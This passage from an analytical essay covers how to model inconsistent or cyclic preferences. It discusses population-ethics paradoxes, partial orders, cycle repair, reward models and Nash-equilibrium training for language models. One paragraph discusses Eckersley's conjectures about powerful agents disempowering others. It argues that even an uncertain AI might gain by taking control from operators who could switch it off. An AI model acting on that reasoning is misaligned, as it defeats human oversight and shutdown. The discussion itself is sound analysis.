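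If the options did stay the same, the builder can show the doctor all three judgements together and describe what each one trades away. Choosing Bruno over Amara gives up four years of life for one year of waiting. Choosing Celia over Bruno gives up three years of life for seven years of waiting. Together, these choices give up seven years of life for eight years of waiting, but the doctor refuses that same trade by choosing Amara over Celia. The doctor may reply that four years of life should have counted after all, and that Amara should come before Bruno. The order is then Amara, Celia, Bruno. This correction respects the doctor because the doctor made it, and for a reason they recognise.

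A correction is harder to justify if software makes it alone. Reversing any one of the three judgements would remove the cycle, so making the smallest possible change doesn't determine a single order. The software could reverse the judgement that the doctor repeated least consistently, but people can waver over a correct judgement and consistently repeat a mistaken one. It could also choose the reversal that best fits a formula estimated from the doctor's other answers. That would at least use the doctor's own values, but it assumes that the formula combines them correctly.

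Some people will keep the cycle. A doctor might see the three judgements side by side, consider the example of the three hospitals, and still hold that a seven-year gap changes what matters in a way that smaller gaps do not. This is a considered judgement of a kind that Rachels and Temkin have defended. A partial order that drops part of the cycle no longer describes what the doctor thinks. The builder may have good grounds for disagreeing with the doctor, or may need a transitive order for a system that has to act. In either case, the builder should record the change as their own decision and keep the doctor's original answers.

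The builder should be more cautious about calling a broken chain a mistake than a cycle, because the money pump argument against cycles doesn't apply to broken chains. The doctor who wouldn't compare Amara with Celia may not have noticed that her other two judgements are relevant to that pair. The builder can point this out and ask again, but should leave the pair unranked if she still declines.

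## What a partial order does with principles that form a cycle

The kidney doctor's cycle came from judgements about particular patients. General principles can also together imply a cycle, even when each seems too weak a claim to reject. The best-known examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people exist. A health service makes such comparisons when it chooses between providing fertility treatment and extending the lives of existing patients.

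### Parfit's mere addition paradox

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the mere addition paradox in 1984. A short version compares three populations in which each person has a level of lifetime welfare. Any life with welfare above zero is worth living.

| Population | Who exists |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 100, plus 199 million others at level 1 |
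| Z | 200 million people at level 2 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same number of people have more welfare in total (400 million points instead of 299 million) and share it equally. But A seems better than Z, where every life is barely worth living. If A is better than Z and Z is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement.

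Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that, for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Most people want to reject it, and the easiest way is to deny that A+ is no worse than A. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius (2022) notes that one reason to do so is the great inequality the extra people introduce.

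### Four conditions that form a cycle

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that replace Parfit's first judgement with something harder to deny. The simplest uses four conditions:

- Quality: at least one equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: raising the welfare of everyone who exists, while adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make a population worse.
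- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of worse-off people such that it would be at least as good to put everyone on a given level in between.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

Inequality aversion is weaker than it sounds. Arrhenius points out that a theory could satisfy it and still require 100 people to rise from level 0 to level 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10.

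The following cycle uses the proof in Thomas's (2016) *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. These numbers work if A is good enough for the quality condition and 199 million extra people are enough for inequality aversion. If not, larger numbers will work.

| Population | Who exists | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | | |
| A+ | 1 million at 101, 199 million at 1 | At least as good | Dominance addition |
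| B | 200 million at 2 | At least as good | Inequality aversion |
| Z | 200 million at 3 | Better | Egalitarian dominance |
| A again | 1 million at 100 | At least as good | Quality |

By transitivity, A is better than itself, which is impossible.

Dropping completeness doesn't remove the contradiction, because the proof doesn't use completeness. Suppose dominance addition says only that A+ is not worse than A, so that the two may be incomparable. The other three conditions still make A at least as good as Z, Z better than B, and B at least as good as A+. A is then better than A+, which dominance addition rules out. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) proved a similar result from five conditions and explicitly allowed populations to be incomparable. A partial-order model must therefore weaken at least one of the conditions.

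### Why one unranked link is not enough

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests a way to weaken principles that form a cycle. If one option is at least as good as another under a principle, the model may leave the two unranked but may not rank the second above the first. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction" of the principle. He prefers it to accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions because he thinks doing so would be irresponsible in a high-stakes AI system while people disagree so much about which to accept.

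His first theorem is that a model which escapes a cycle in this way must leave at least two of the cycle's links unranked. If it left only the link between A and Z unranked, it would still put Z above B, B at least level with A+, and A+ at least level with A. By transitivity, Z would be above A, so the model would rank the pair after all. The same reasoning applies to any other single link, which is why the doctor with a cycle of three patients could not withdraw just one judgement.

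The proof assumes transitivity, so someone who thinks, like Temkin, that "better" can run in a cycle gets no reason from it to leave anything unranked. The proof also needs at least one link in the cycle to be strict. Eckersley writes every link as "at least as good as", so a model could satisfy them all by ranking the four populations as exactly equal. His definitions exclude this because they don't allow two different options to be equal. In a model that allows ties, the strict link has to come from egalitarian dominance, under which Z is strictly better than B. Arrhenius likewise notes that a theory that ranks all populations as equally good violates only egalitarian dominance among his five conditions.

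Two unranked links also make other pairs unranked. The four populations form six pairs, and the model loses at least three of them.

| Links left unranked | What the model still ranks, best first | Unranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance addition and inequality aversion | A, Z, B | 3 |
| Dominance addition and quality | Z, B, A+ | 3 |
| Inequality aversion and quality | A+, A (separately: Z, B) | 4 |

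In the first row, for example, the model cannot rank A+ against Z. If A+ were above Z, it would also be above B, and if it were below Z, it would also be below A, but the model leaves A+ unranked against both A and B. The table omits choices that give up egalitarian dominance, because few people doubt that a population is better if everyone in it is better off.

### Broome's vague neutral level

The second row of the table matches John Broome's theory in *Weighing Lives*. Broome defines a neutral level of lifetime welfare, at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. To value a population, he subtracts the neutral level from each person's welfare and adds up the results.

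Any precise neutral level causes problems. Bykvist (2007) explains that if it is the level of a fairly good life, a population of miserable people can be better than a much larger population with good lives. If it is much lower, the Repugnant Conclusion becomes more troublesome. Broome responds that the neutral level is vague. A model-builder can turn this vagueness into a partial order with a rule from *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates*, under which one population is at least as good as another only if it has at least as much value at every level in a range.

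Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5. The table gives the value of each population in millions of points.

| Neutral level | A | A+ | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
| 5 | 95 | −700 | −600 | −400 |

Z ranks above B, and B above A+, at every neutral level because the three populations are the same size. A ranks last at one end of the range of neutral levels and first at the other, so it is unranked against all three. The only unranked links are dominance addition and quality. Eckersley also thinks Broome's theory appears to meet his minimum.

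But no precise neutral level satisfies both conditions. Below about 1, Z is better than A, which violates quality. Above about 2.5, A is better than A+, which violates dominance addition. Between those levels, both conditions fail. The partial order violates neither condition only because neither fails at every level.

With this range, the model still implies a milder version of the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population of 100 million people at level 6 is better than A at every neutral level from 0 to 5. It also fails to rank adding 200 million people at level 1 above adding a million at level −10, whose lives are worse than nothing.

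The model also has a problem that Broome calls "greedy" neutrality. Suppose everyone in A drops from level 100 to 99, which is clearly worse. If a million people at level 3 also come into existence, the model no longer ranks the result below A. Adding people at level 3 was supposed to be neither good nor bad, yet it cancels the harm to everyone else.

### Parfit's appeal to imprecision

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, leaves different links in the cycle unranked. He argues that very different things can be "imprecisely equally good", a relation much like Chang's parity. Slightly improving one of them need not make it better than the other, so "not worse than" is not transitive.

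Parfit applies the idea of imprecise equality to a long series of populations. In the first, A, everyone is at welfare level 100. In Raised A Plus, the same number of people are at 101, and a million times as many others are at 95. B is as large as Raised A Plus, but everyone is at 99. Parfit accepts that Raised A Plus is better than A, but suggests that Raised A Plus and B are only imprecisely equally good. B has more welfare, shared more equally, but its best lives are slightly less good. Similar steps lead down to a population whose lives are barely worth living. If enough of these steps are between populations that are only imprecisely equally good, Parfit can still say that A is better than the last population.

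Eckersley's theorem explains why this needs a long series. Parfit also considers a series with only two steps. In Alpha, as many people as in A are at level 200, and a million times as many others are at level 1. In Y, everyone in this larger population is at level 2. Parfit holds that Alpha is better than A and A is better than Y, so transitivity requires Alpha to be better than Y, and the two cannot be left unranked. Parfit accepts this, even though Y has about twice as much welfare, equally shared. Parfit's reason is that lives at level 2 would contain no art, science or deep friendship.

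That reason is much weaker when the best lives fall only from 101 to 99. Parfit concedes that calling Raised A Plus and B imprecisely equal is not plausible in itself, but defends it as less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

Arrhenius argues that the steps in the long series don't involve the conflict of values that Parfit needs. In B, the best things in life get slightly worse for a few people but could get better for a million times as many. The two populations could even contain the same art and friendship and differ only in how suffering is shared out, in which case moving to B would sacrifice no quality.

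A second objection replaces inequality aversion with a weaker condition called non-elitism, which says that a change is an improvement if one of the best-off people loses slightly and enough worse-off people each gain at least as much. One person's loss and one other person's equal gain may be hard to compare, but if the model still can't rank the change as an improvement when a million people gain, its incomparability is greedy too. Applied in many small steps, non-elitism implies inequality aversion, so Parfit has to reject non-elitism at some step.

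In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome (2025) now doubts that incompleteness is needed in some of these debates. He argues that a complete and precise ranking can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion even if some small loss of quality is always worth a large enough gain in numbers. The losses can shrink so fast that welfare never reaches a very low level, as in the reply to spectrum arguments that draws on Zeno's paradox. This doesn't help with the four conditions, because their cycle has only four links and no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy them all.

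### Probabilities over complete rankings

Eckersley's other proposal keeps every ranking complete but assigns a probability to each. A system might give a 70% probability to A being better than Z and 30% to Z being better. This suits someone who thinks there is a correct ranking but doesn't know what it is.

The second theorem gives the minimum uncertainty such a system can have. A complete, transitive ranking cannot contain a cycle, so each possible ranking violates at least one link in a cycle of n + 1 links. The probabilities that each link is violated must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one principle must fail with a probability of at least 1/(n + 1). Eckersley reaches the same figure by extending to longer chains what is in effect the triangle inequality, used earlier to test people's choices.

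If the principles require A over B, B over C, and C over A, three equally likely rankings can reach the limit for this three-link cycle.

| Ranking, best first | Probability | Principle violated |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | C over A |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | A over B |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | B over C |

Each principle fails with a probability of exactly one third, and no other assignment of probabilities could bring all three below that.

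At least one of the four population conditions must fail with a probability of at least one quarter, but spreading the doubt evenly would mean a 25% chance that it is *not* better for everyone to be better off. If someone is certain of egalitarian dominance, at least one of the other three conditions must fail with a probability of a third or more. In Broome's theory, only dominance addition and quality are in doubt. If every neutral level from 0 to 5 is equally likely, dominance addition fails with a probability of about 80% and quality with a probability of about 50%.

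The minimum becomes less informative as cycles get longer. In a cycle of 100 links, every principle could be 99% likely to hold. The conflict remains even when the minimum is very small, because at least one of the 100 principles must be false.

### What uncertain satisfaction achieves

Uncertain satisfaction replaces "at least as good" with "not worse". This standard is much weaker, because a model meets it whenever it doesn't rank the pair. A model that ranked no populations would uncertainly satisfy every principle in this section. Arrhenius similarly describes Parfit's solution as rejecting inequality aversion but being compatible with a weaker version of it.

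In its original wording, dominance addition requires only that the change "doesn't make a population worse", so a model that leaves A and A+ unranked satisfies it completely. Broome's range therefore violates only one of the four conditions as stated, the quality condition. But most people wanted to protect the judgement that a million excellent lives are at least as good as 200 million that are barely worth living, and the model cannot include that judgement.

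A partial order may still be the best available guide for a system that must avoid taking sides. If the principles are inconsistent and nobody knows which to reject, leaving some comparisons open is more honest than ranking the options arbitrarily. It also warns users that a decision depends on a disputed principle.

A partial order is much less convincing as a description of what people think. Eckersley suggests that a person may be torn between objectives that cannot be traded off. But someone can be confident about each of the four comparisons and notice the conflict only when they see all four together. That person isn't torn between A and A+, or between A and Z. A partial order must leave out at least two of the person's judgements or reverse one, so it cannot represent someone who holds them all. Calling the missing comparisons "uncertain" attributes to the person a doubt they may not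 have.

A survey that accepts "can't say" would help to show whether a person's preferences were incomplete from the start or became so later. A partial order may fit the preferences of someone who couldn't rank two of the pairs when first asked. If they instead gave four firm answers and withdrew two after seeing all four together, they changed their mind, and the partial order describes only their later view.

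### Two conjectures about certainty and power

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about powerful AI systems. The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended, and where more is always better, will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if those agents are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

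The reasoning is that an agent with a very specific goal has reason to expect opposition, and therefore to remove anyone who might oppose it, while an agent that is unsure what is right is more likely to tolerate others. Eckersley compares this with totalitarian politics, which he says has often been based on moral certainty. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and neither follows from the two theorems, which are about how options are ranked, not how agents acquire power.

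The unanimity rule also gives a reason to doubt the second conjecture. Under this rule, an agent prefers any action that does better on all of its objectives, however unsure it is about their relative importance. A system might be unable to rank total welfare against average welfare but calculate that taking control from its operators would increase both. The conjecture's exception may then apply to the operators, because people who can switch a system off threaten almost any objective it might have.

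## Representations that allow cycles or context-dependent judgements

A partial order cannot contain a cycle, and it ranks two options the same way whatever other options are available. If a person's judgements violate either restriction, a model-builder can either alter the judgements to fit or choose a different kind of model.

### Repairing a cycle

The kidney doctor compares two patients by years gained if the difference is at least five years, and otherwise by time waited. Suppose we add Daniel, who has waited as long as Celia but would gain only ten years. The doctor then makes six judgements, one for each pair. Three of them form the cycle, with Bruno ranked above Amara, Celia above Bruno, and Amara above Celia. The other three rank each of these patients above Daniel.

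One repair merges the options in a cycle by treating them all as equal. Amara, Bruno and Celia then tie, with Daniel below them. The result is always unique, and software can find it quickly even for a long list. Merging suits a person who thought the options were equal but had to pick one each time. In the kidney doctor's case, merging keeps the three judgements about Daniel but replaces the other three with ties the doctor never reported.

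Merging can produce absurd ties. Suppose the list also includes Alma, who matches Amara except that she has waited six months longer. The doctor ranks Alma above Amara and Celia, but puts Bruno above Alma because he has waited longer still. Alma is then in a cycle with the other three, so merging makes her equal to Amara, even though Amara is worse in one respect and better in none. A single careless answer can also tie every patient on a list. If a doctor ranks 20 patients consistently but once puts the last above the first, merging makes all 20 equal.

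The other repair deletes as few judgements as possible. For the original four patients, deleting any one of the three judgements in the cycle is enough.

| Deleted judgement | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Bruno over Amara | Amara, Celia, Bruno, Daniel |
| Celia over Bruno | Bruno, Amara, Celia, Daniel |
| Amara over Celia | Celia, Bruno, Amara, Daniel |

Each repair deletes one of the six judgements and keeps the other five, which by transitivity imply the reverse of the deleted one. The three repairs are equally small, but each puts a different patient first.

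Adding Alma makes "Celia over Bruno" the only judgement whose deletion breaks every cycle. Adding a near-copy of Bruno instead would make "Amara over Celia" the only such judgement. Which judgement to delete therefore depends on who else is on the list.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* studies a version of this method that also adds judgements until every pair is ranked. It proves that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every case as the list grows. Of all possible patterns of judgement over four options, only 16% have a unique smallest repair, and the average pattern has about five. With five options, 10% have a unique smallest repair and the average is more than nine. But these figures include patterns with unranked pairs, which the method has to fill in one way or the other. If a person ranks all six pairs of four options,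 48 of the 64 possible patterns have a unique smallest repair. Much of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring a complete ranking, which a partial-order model doesn't need.

The same work covers HodgeRank, an algorithm that gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the judgements as closely as possible. It is fast and gives a single ranking if ties are allowed. When every pair is ranked, the order depends only on each option's wins minus its losses. For the original four patients, it gives the same result as merging. When Alma is added, Alma and Bruno tie for first place, Amara and Celia tie behind them, and Daniel comes last. Alma stays above Amara, but HodgeRank reverses the doctor's ranking of Celia above Bruno.

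These repairs are appealing because they need no new data, but which one is smallest depends on what counts as a change. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav asks whether adding a judgement alters a person's preferences more than removing one does, which can't be settled from the judgements alone.

### Utility for pairs

The economist and mathematician Peter Fishburn thought that some preference cycles need no correction. He argues in *Nontransitive Preferences* that "reasonable people sometimes hold nontransitive or cyclic preference patterns". In one example, each of four bets pays $7,000, $8,000, $9,000 or $10,000, depending on which of four equally likely events happens. The bets are equally good under expected utility theory. But Fishburn arranges the prizes so that the first bet pays more than the second in three of the four events. The same is true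 of the second bet compared with the third, the third with the fourth, and the fourth with the first. Someone who prefers whichever of two bets will probably pay more therefore has cyclic preferences.

Fishburn's skew-symmetric utility assigns a number φ(A, B) to each pair of options instead of a number to each option. A is better than B if φ(A, B) is positive, and swapping the options changes only the sign, so φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B). For lotteries, the model averages φ over every pair of outcomes, one from each lottery. As *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) explains, ordinary expected utility is the special case where φ(A, B) is the difference between two scores, u(A) − u(B). The general form requires neither transitivity nor independence.

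Assigning a separate number to every pair does little more than record the answers, and the numbers can't be used to predict the judgement about a new patient. Fishburn also describes a model that extends to new cases because it works from features. It converts the difference on each feature into points, which need not be proportional to the difference, and adds them up. For the kidney doctor, each year of waiting could count for one point, and each year gained could count for a tenth of a point if the difference is under five years and ten points otherwise.

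| Pair | Points for years gained | Points for waiting | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and Bruno | Amara 0.4 | Bruno 1 | Bruno |
| Bruno and Celia | Bruno 0.3 | Celia 7 | Celia |
| Amara and Celia | Amara 70 | Celia 8 | Amara |

This model keeps the whole cycle and applies to any patient whose gain and wait are known. Unlike any repaired ranking, it also preserves the doctor's view that a large difference in years gained changes what matters.

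### Language models and cyclic preferences

Developers of language models face the same choice on a larger scale. They usually collect people's comparisons of pairs of responses and fit a reward model that gives each response one score, so the resulting ranking cannot contain a cycle. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with a list of numbers called a preference embedding. In the simplest case, the numbers place each response on a circle, and a response beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three evenly spaced responses form a cycle, while three within the same half of the circle form an ordinary ranking. With a long enough list, the model can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of responses. It processes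 each response only once, so comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 100 runs, whereas a model that reads two responses at a time would need 4,950.

To test their model, Zhang and colleagues built four data sets of cyclic preferences, such as one in which honest responses beat truthful ones, truthful ones beat helpful ones, and helpful ones beat honest ones. The model predicted every comparison correctly, while a standard reward model got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking could score above 67% on such cycles. The test shows that the model can learn cycles built into the data, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences contain them.

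On RewardBench, a test of ordinary preference judgements, the new model beat the standard one by 7.4 percentage points when both used a small language model, but by only 1.3 points with a larger one. Some of that gain may come from the embedding's extra flexibility rather than from its ability to represent cycles.

If three responses are evenly spaced around the circle, a fourth cannot beat them all, because no half of the circle contains all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that a similar problem arises in any fixed number of dimensions, where there is always some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single response. Their model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so a clearly superior response can have a very high score. With one small language model, this approach improved accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by about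 1.2 percentage points.

A modeller can use a similar split to see how much of a set of answers fits a ranking. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 55% of the time. The margins (the share for the first option minus the share for the second) are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The best-fitting scores are 0.10 for A, −0.03 for C and −0.07 for B.

| Pair | Margin | Explained by scores | Left over |
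|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| B over C | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| C over A | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.23 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, with the same margin at each step, and in all three pairs it is larger than the part that fits a ranking.

It is uncertain how often real preferences require such a model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes pooled human judgements and the judgements of language models as "routinely intransitive". The older evidence it cites comes from studies by May and Tversky, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that evidence weaker than commonly believed. The percentages in the example above also fit a mixture of transitive rankings, so they don't show that any individual has cyclic preferences.

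### Training toward a Nash equilibrium

A model that allows cycles does not specify which option to choose from a cycle. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed using a Nash equilibrium from game theory. They first train a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. They then imagine two players who each try to produce the response people prefer. Each player chooses a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching policy.

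For the three options above, let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C. The policy must break even against each option, because a rival could exploit any option that beat it on average:

- Against A, its gains from C must equal its losses from B, so 0.1c = 0.4b.
- Against B, its gains from A must equal its losses from C, so 0.4a = 0.2c.
- Against C, its gains from B must equal its losses from A, so 0.2b = 0.1a.

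Hence a is twice b, and c is four times b. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the equilibrium probabilities are 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C.

Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is unique except when certain ties occur, and that any option that beats every other gets all the probability. According to the paper, a standard reward model given the same comparisons ranks responses by how often they beat a random rival, provided it has enough data and no limit on the scores it can assign. That puts A first, with an average win rate of 57.5% against the other two.

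*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also preserves cycles, by treating the comparisons as a network with weighted links. A simple method of this kind starts at one option, repeatedly picks another at random, and moves to it with the probability that people prefer it to the current one. Each option's probability is the share of time the method spends there.

| Method | A | B | C |
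|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| Simple random walk | 40% | 28% | 32% |

The scores and the random walk favour A, while the equilibrium favours C. Each row uses the same comparisons from people, so the difference comes entirely from the builder's choice of method.

In practice, most training methods also penalise a policy for moving far from the original language model, which shifts the equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that another algorithm can reach the equilibrium without this penalty, provided there is such an equilibrium that gives every response some probability.

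Randomising may often be unnecessary. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) examined samples of 64 responses to the same prompt. In 73.8% of the samples, the response with the best average win rate beat each of the other 63, so the equilibrium strategy was to choose it every time. The comparisons came from a preference model, so the figure may differ for people's ethical judgements.

### Whether randomising is acceptable in ethics

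Munos and colleagues defend the lottery as a way to respect disagreement. They imagine three equally common types of people: the first prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is evenly split on the other pairs. Each type's answers fit a partial order with a single ranked pair, but the pooled answers form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each response a third of the probability. If the first type becomes slightly rarer, the equilibrium barely changes, but a reward model always chooses response 1. If that type becomes slightly more common, the reward model always chooses response 2.

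Halpern and colleagues prove that, among methods that use only anonymous pairwise comparisons, the maximal lottery comes as close as possible to the best achievable total welfare in the worst case, apart from small terms. But the theorem assumes that every person has a complete numerical utility function, which partial-order models reject. This argument and the earlier one also concern fairness between people, so they give less support to randomising over one person's cycle.

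Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, offer a reason that does apply to one person. Someone with cyclic preferences who can choose any lottery over the options can pick the maximal lottery and has no reason to swap it for anything else, so the money pump never starts. This works only until the draw, because if the lottery selects C, the person would still rather have B and has to refuse that swap to avoid exploitation.

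The probabilities are also hard to justify as a way to treat patients. Each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, so if the margin of A over B rose from 0.4 to 0.6, A's chance would fall from 2/7 to 2/9 and C's would rise from 4/7 to 6/9. This makes sense in a game, because a rival has more reason to play A, and C beats A. But a hospital has no rival to play against, and a patient whose claim has become stronger would reasonably object to a smaller chance of a kidney.

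Near-copies cause a further problem. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies do not affect the lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. If people prefer a near-copy of C to C by any margin, and compare it with A and B just as they compare C, the near-copy gets C's entire 4/7 probability and C gets none.

Wang observes that tossing a coin seems fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but often seems inappropriate for a serious choice, such as whether to join a war of resistance or stay with an ailing mother. When deciding who lives, people may want a reason they can give to the person not chosen.

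Some decisions allow options to be combined in fixed shares instead of chosen by lottery. Brandl and Brandt describe 100 delegates whose majority votes on budget proposals form a cycle, with margins of 40, 10 and 10 votes. Using the lottery's probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 as shares produces one compromise budget. This assumes that the value of spending doesn't depend on how much a department already has, and it doesn't work for something indivisible, such as a single kidney. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the simultaneous game with a sequential one, in which a second policy sees the first response and tries to produce one that people prefer. In the example, it would answer A with C, so a user would see an improvement on the first response, although B would still beat C.

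All these numerical models give a value to every pair. They can reproduce the first doctor's pattern by setting the margin of Amara over Bruno to 1 and the other two margins to 0. A maximal lottery then gives Bruno zero probability and can split the rest between Amara and Celia in any proportion. But a margin of 0 doesn't distinguish "equal" from "can't say", so the builder still has to record those answers separately.

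### Choices that depend on the menu

Pairwise comparisons cannot capture some patterns of preference. niplav gives the example of someone who prefers A to B when only those two are available, but B to A when C is available as well. A choice function can record this because it lists the options a person finds acceptable from each menu separately. This requires far more data as options are added, since three options form only four menus of at least two options, while 20 form more than a million.

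In a well-known example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest will not take the last apple from a bowl but will happily take one if another remains.

| Menu | What the guest finds acceptable |
|---|---|
| Go without, or take apple 1 | Go without |
| Go without, take apple 1, or take apple 2 | Take either apple |

A partial-order model treats an option as acceptable if no available option is better. The first row therefore requires going without to be better than taking apple 1. But going without is also available in the second row, where taking apple 1 is acceptable. No partial order over these three options can produce both rows. This argument doesn't depend on transitivity, so a model that allows cycles can't produce them either.

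The guest violates what Sen called contraction consistency, which requires that an option acceptable from a large menu stay acceptable when the menu shrinks. Any model that picks the unbeaten options satisfies this condition.

Some judgements that change between menus can be represented without a choice function. The philosopher Joe Horton imagined two children trapped in a collapsing building. A rescuer can save one child or both, and would lose both arms either way. Many people think the rescuer may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but that saving only one child would be wrong when saving both requires no greater sacrifice.

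| Menu | Permissible |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, or save one | Either |
| Do nothing, save one, or save both | Do nothing or save both |

Saving one child is permissible from the first menu and wrong from the second, so its status depends on what else the rescuer could do. Yet a simple partial order produces both rows. It ranks saving both above saving one and does not rank doing nothing against either. This is the first doctor's pattern, with saving both in place of Amara, saving one in place of Bruno and doing nothing in place of Celia. A complete ranking cannot produce it, because both rescues would have to tie with doing nothing, which would make saving one as good as saving both.

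A partial order allows the rescuer's judgement but not the guest's. Saving one child can become unacceptable when an option is added, because the new option may be better. For the guest, adding a second apple makes taking the first acceptable. A partial order rules this out because an option that is already worse than another available one stays worse when more are added.

A partial order can match the verdicts and still misdescribe the rescuer's values. Many people would say that saving one child is better than saving nobody, even though morality doesn't require the sacrifice. On that view, "better" ranks all three options, and what is permissible also depends on how much the rescuer must sacrifice. A model builder who infers "better" from what people consider permissible would then wrongly record saving one child and saving nobody as incomparable.

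### Redescribing the options

Defenders of ordinary rankings reply that the guest's options have changed. Taking the last apple leaves the others with none, while taking one of two doesn't. If these are different options, the guest has a simple ranking: taking an apple and leaving one is best, going without comes next, and taking the last apple is worst.

This reply is convincing for the guest, but the same method could remove any cycle, and transitivity would then rule nothing out. For example, a model builder could split "the kidney goes to Amara" into "to Amara instead of Bruno" and "to Amara instead of Celia". Doing this for all three patients turns the kidney doctor's three options into six, and the cycle disappears.

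Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if the difference could justify preferring one to the other. Leaving nothing for other guests is such a difference. It is harder to see why the identity of the losing patient should change how good it is for Amara to receive a kidney, although a follower of Temkin might say that it does. The builder must therefore decide which differences matter before using consistency as a test.

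Redescription also makes some comparisons impossible to observe. A guest cannot choose between taking the last apple and taking an apple that leaves one behind, because the bowl contains either one apple or two. Researchers can still ask people which is better.

### Values, reasons and norms

A choice function records that the guest leaves the last apple, but not why. Someone who knew the rule "don't take the last one" could predict, without asking, that the guest would also leave the last biscuit or the last empty seat.

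Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a model should represent those reasons and values directly. It could learn evaluative concepts and whether a person is willing to trade them off. They regard learned rewards as suitable only for narrow tasks where people make such trade-offs. They favour role-specific norms and want the people affected to negotiate them.

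In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick models of value", which would distinguish what people value from impulses, habits and social pressure. An ordering that puts career above relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. An ordering also cannot represent that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. Partial orders have both limitations, since leaving pairs unranked adds no information about reasons.

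Edelman and colleagues also point out that choosing which comparisons to ask people to make requires a theory of value. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, a researcher has to know that promises under pressure and conflicts between truth and kindness are relevant.

The proposal requires richer data, such as interviews, explanations and judgements about which reasons count, and it has much less evidence behind it. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. People's explanations may also be wrong. For example, the guest may cite politeness but be avoiding embarrassment.

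A further objection is that values and norms can conflict in the same way options do. A transplant panel's role includes doing the most good with each kidney and being fair to those who have waited longest. The first doctor could accept both norms and still be unable to choose between Amara and Celia.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide moral decisions by machines into stages in which a system evaluates the options, works out which are permissible, and then selects one. Their example is software that must decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it fits a norm that protects children, while keeping it fits a norm that preserves historical records. The system has to weigh these norms or put one first, and sometimes no option will be permissible. The evaluation stage needs to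 produce "at least" a partial ranking, so the model still uses a partial order even though it was meant to replace one.

Negotiation can settle such conflicts for practical purposes. Wang describes simulations of hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States, each with fixed settings for trade-offs such as medical urgency against distance. Once officials adopt a policy, it produces a single ranking of patients for each liver. But the simulations can eliminate only policies that do worse on some outcomes and no better on any. To choose among the rest, officials must weigh total deaths against unequal access between regions, so they now face a hard comparison between policies instead of patients. This is an improvement, because they can debate the policy in public before they know which patients it will favour.

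### Matching the model to the failure

| Where a partial order fails | Alternative | What it keeps | What it discards | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
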